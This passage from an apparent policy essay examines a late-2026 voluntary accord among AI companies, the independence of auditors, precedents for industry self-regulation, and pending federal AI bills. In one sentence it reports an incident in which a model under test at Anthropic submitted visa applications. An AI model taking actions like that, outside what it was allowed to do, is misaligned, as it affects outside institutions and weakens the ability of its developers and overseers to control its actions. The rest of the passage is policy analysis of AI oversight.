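- internal controls that track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on hacking and on biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
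- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three

The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems, and to meet regularly to agree on standards.

None of this commits anyone to slow down. PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026) noted that many of the executives in Washington that day had called for a slowdown, but the document they signed makes each company responsible for its own technology and does not limit the race between them. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

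The accord also does little to help rivals trust one another. Each company's reports go to its own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show its results to the public, the government or a competitor. It carries no penalty either. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call.

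Much then depends on the outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave the worst risks out of the auditor's instructions. Desai's objection is sound, although she runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

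An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. They reported in 2013 that these auditors gave far fewer false passes and that the factories then polluted less. AI companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories normally did.

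### What has happened under the accord

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the administration's work on AI, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action was a response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

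The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It adopted its charter in mid-October and began work, as reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days started then, they would end around the middle of February 2027.

On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, which the accord had lacked. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In early December the first deadlines had not arrived, so there was no audit to assess yet.

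Supporters of limited government have reason to be uneasy about this arrangement, even though no law requires it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting that set the dates. His agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. A company that reports an incident to the task force is therefore reporting it to one of the officials who could punish the company, under an instruction that Congress never passed. This is informal government pressure, and it might also make companies slower to report.

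Other industries have tried promises of this kind. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted an environmental and safety code called Responsible Care. For years nobody penalised members that ignored it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no sign that joining made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

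Nuclear power is a better example of self-policing. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and tells chief executives how theirs compare. But most of those utilities did not compete for customers, and each knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They also answered to a federal regulator. The institute repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

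### Laws that ask for less than a licence

A country that finds promises too weak can pass smaller laws instead of requiring licenses. These laws can make a rival's conduct visible, which helps agreements hold, or make racing more expensive. Each avoids at least one of the main limited-government objections.

| Measure | Objection it mostly avoids | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Officials know too little to choose precautions | A company can promise very little |
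| Incident reporting | Officials cannot predict harms | It misses whatever nobody noticed |
| Whistleblower protection | Compliance is costly and officials play favourites | Employees see only part of the company |
| Outside audits | Officials have too much discretion | Auditors want the company to hire them again |
| Liability | Rules written in advance will be wrong | A company cannot pay for a catastrophe |
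| Expiry dates | Mistaken rules last for ever | Companies may try to wait the rule out |

A published framework and a duty to report incidents both leave engineering decisions to the company, and neither lets an official delay a release. Incident reports are most useful if people have no reason to hide things. Since 1976, American aviation has encouraged openness by sending pilots' confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation that a pilot reports within ten days. An AI law could copy this by sending reports to a technical body instead of a prosecutor. It would have to exclude serious harm to outsiders from this protection, or a company could escape responsibility for a break-in by reporting it.

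Whistleblower protection is perhaps the easiest of these measures for a libertarian to accept, because it adds almost no paperwork and gives officials no opportunity to favour one company over another. However, California's law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so a researcher who notices something alarming while doing other work may not qualify.

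Audits cost more, but private auditors can do them, so a legislature could require audits without letting any official judge a model. According to Beier and MacCarthy, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law that makes yearly audits compulsory. Either company could already have hired an auditor voluntarily. They may have supported the law because each wanted its rivals to bear the same burden, as the executives' premise would predict, or because both expected the audits to be easy. A legislature that took the Gujarat result seriously would have someone other than the company choose the auditor.

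### Making racing more expensive

Liability, by contrast, changes the profits in the table directly. Suppose racing adds four percentage points to the yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. If courts made the company pay in full, its expected cost would rise by $4 billion a year. That is more than the $3 billion it gains by racing, so it would slow down even if its rivals did not.

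If victims could prove fault only half the time, the expected cost would be $2 billion, and the company would race. Strict liability would restore the full $4 billion, but if the company had only $50 billion to pay with, the expected cost would fall to $2 billion again. Compulsory insurance could fill some of that gap, though no insurer could cover a disaster that killed millions of people. An insurer would also have its own reasons to inspect the company.

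Free-market writers often prefer courts to regulators, and liability lets a company decide how to be careful. But liability is still a binding rule, and strict liability is a demanding one. A developer that gives away its model could face enormous claims for what strangers do with it, unless the law covers only harms that the model causes on its own. Hawley has said he will introduce a bill on AI companies' liability.

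Any of these measures can include an expiry date. This addresses the worry that a mistaken rule is hard to repeal, because supporters have to win a new vote to keep the rule. The federal law on independent counsels, the special prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expired in 1999, when both parties had tired of it. But a company that expects a rule to lapse soon may do the minimum and spend its money on lobbying against renewal.

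### The bills in December 2026

Five federal proposals range from something close to a disclosure law to full licensing. None had become law by early December. The table lists them from lightest to strictest, although the Thune–Klobuchar bill's position is a guess.

| Proposal | What a company would have to do | What the government could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar | Guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight | Not known | No published text, it seems |
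| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Publish a safety framework and face federal evaluation | A dangerous model | Revised by Trahan, not passed |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Let the Energy Department test advanced models | Release by a developer that refuses | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards, admit evaluators and pay for some harms | A dangerous model, or capabilities that grow too fast | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
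| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Any advanced model without approval | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, not passed |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. In July, Beier and MacCarthy praised an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, for requiring outside audits. Obernolte and Trahan's September bill would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan said it should "just be the start". In December, Hashim and colleagues described a revised version that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. This version no longer overrides stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards.

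Those changes may bring in Democrats who disliked preemption and lose Republicans who wanted it. They also create a problem for civil libertarians, because a regulator that can block a model without applying a published standard has a lot of discretion, possibly more than one that enforces detailed rules. The extent of that discretion would depend largely on how precisely the final text defined "dangerous".

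Hawley's argument for his bill with Blumenthal is more likely to appeal to believers in limited government. He told reporters in September that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". As introduced, the bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model if they refused to take part in the testing programme, so it is closer to licensing than the word "testing" suggests. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

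Thune and Klobuchar have kept the details of their bill private. Aides said in September that it built on a bill the two senators got through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz, who is working with them, said he would like a role for "independent judges" instead of the powerful safety board in Mark Warner's bill. That board would have had access to new models at least 45 days before release.

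The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the five that would clearly let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It therefore comes closest to what the executives said they needed, a rule that slows all the American companies at once. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies would release several generations of models in that time.

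Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so with 51 seats, Democrats would need nine Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 16 Republicans in the Senate and, if every member voted, about 32 in the House.

### Light laws and their critics

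The Cato Institute bases its case for a light law on that arithmetic. In October, Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) called the White House accord a positive step in many ways that could lead to a standard for self-regulation, but said it left some questions about frontier AI unanswered. After the election, Londono argued that the prospect of a veto created a chance for modest regulation that addressed the main concerns without giving up innovation.

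Even a libertarian institute now publishes arguments for some new AI regulation. The veto is a reason to think a light law could pass, but it isn't evidence that such a law would make models safer. Trump might also veto a light law, though he would find it harder to reject a bill that copied the four layers of the accord, because he signed a document acknowledging that those steps might one day become law.

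Thom Tillis wants the companies to write their own limits, in "a kind of Manhattan Project", before Congress puts any of them into law. On 29 September he also suggested a certificate, perhaps like the one for meeting international quality management standards. An outside body grants that certificate after checking how a company runs its processes, and customers can refuse to buy from companies that lack it.

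This approach appeals to believers in limited government because the people who know most would write the standards, and Congress would make binding only what had already worked. If large customers insisted on certificates, caution would also become more profitable, which would move the companies towards the last column of the table. But the leading companies would write the conditions that newcomers had to meet. Tillis set no deadline, and he is retiring from the Senate.

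Critics think this approach is too weak. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate that federal law needed strong standards and independent testing. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The companies are split. Gold and Wu reported in September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

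The critics have a strong case if a company that slows down alone loses out to its rivals. A disclosure law would show the public that companies are racing, but it wouldn't make any of them stop. A fine can deter a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by racing, and the $3 billion in the example is 3,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Supporters of a light law can reply that disclosure might show whether companies that slow down alone do lose out. If companies had to report when they delayed a model for safety reasons, Congress could see whether their customers left.

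Beier and MacCarthy, who think voluntary frameworks are inadequate, suggest a licence that would take effect automatically if the government did not act within a set time. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and can usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A deadline would address much of the free-market worry about delay and prevent officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. But if the government had too few evaluators to finish in time, even a dangerous model would get its licence by default.
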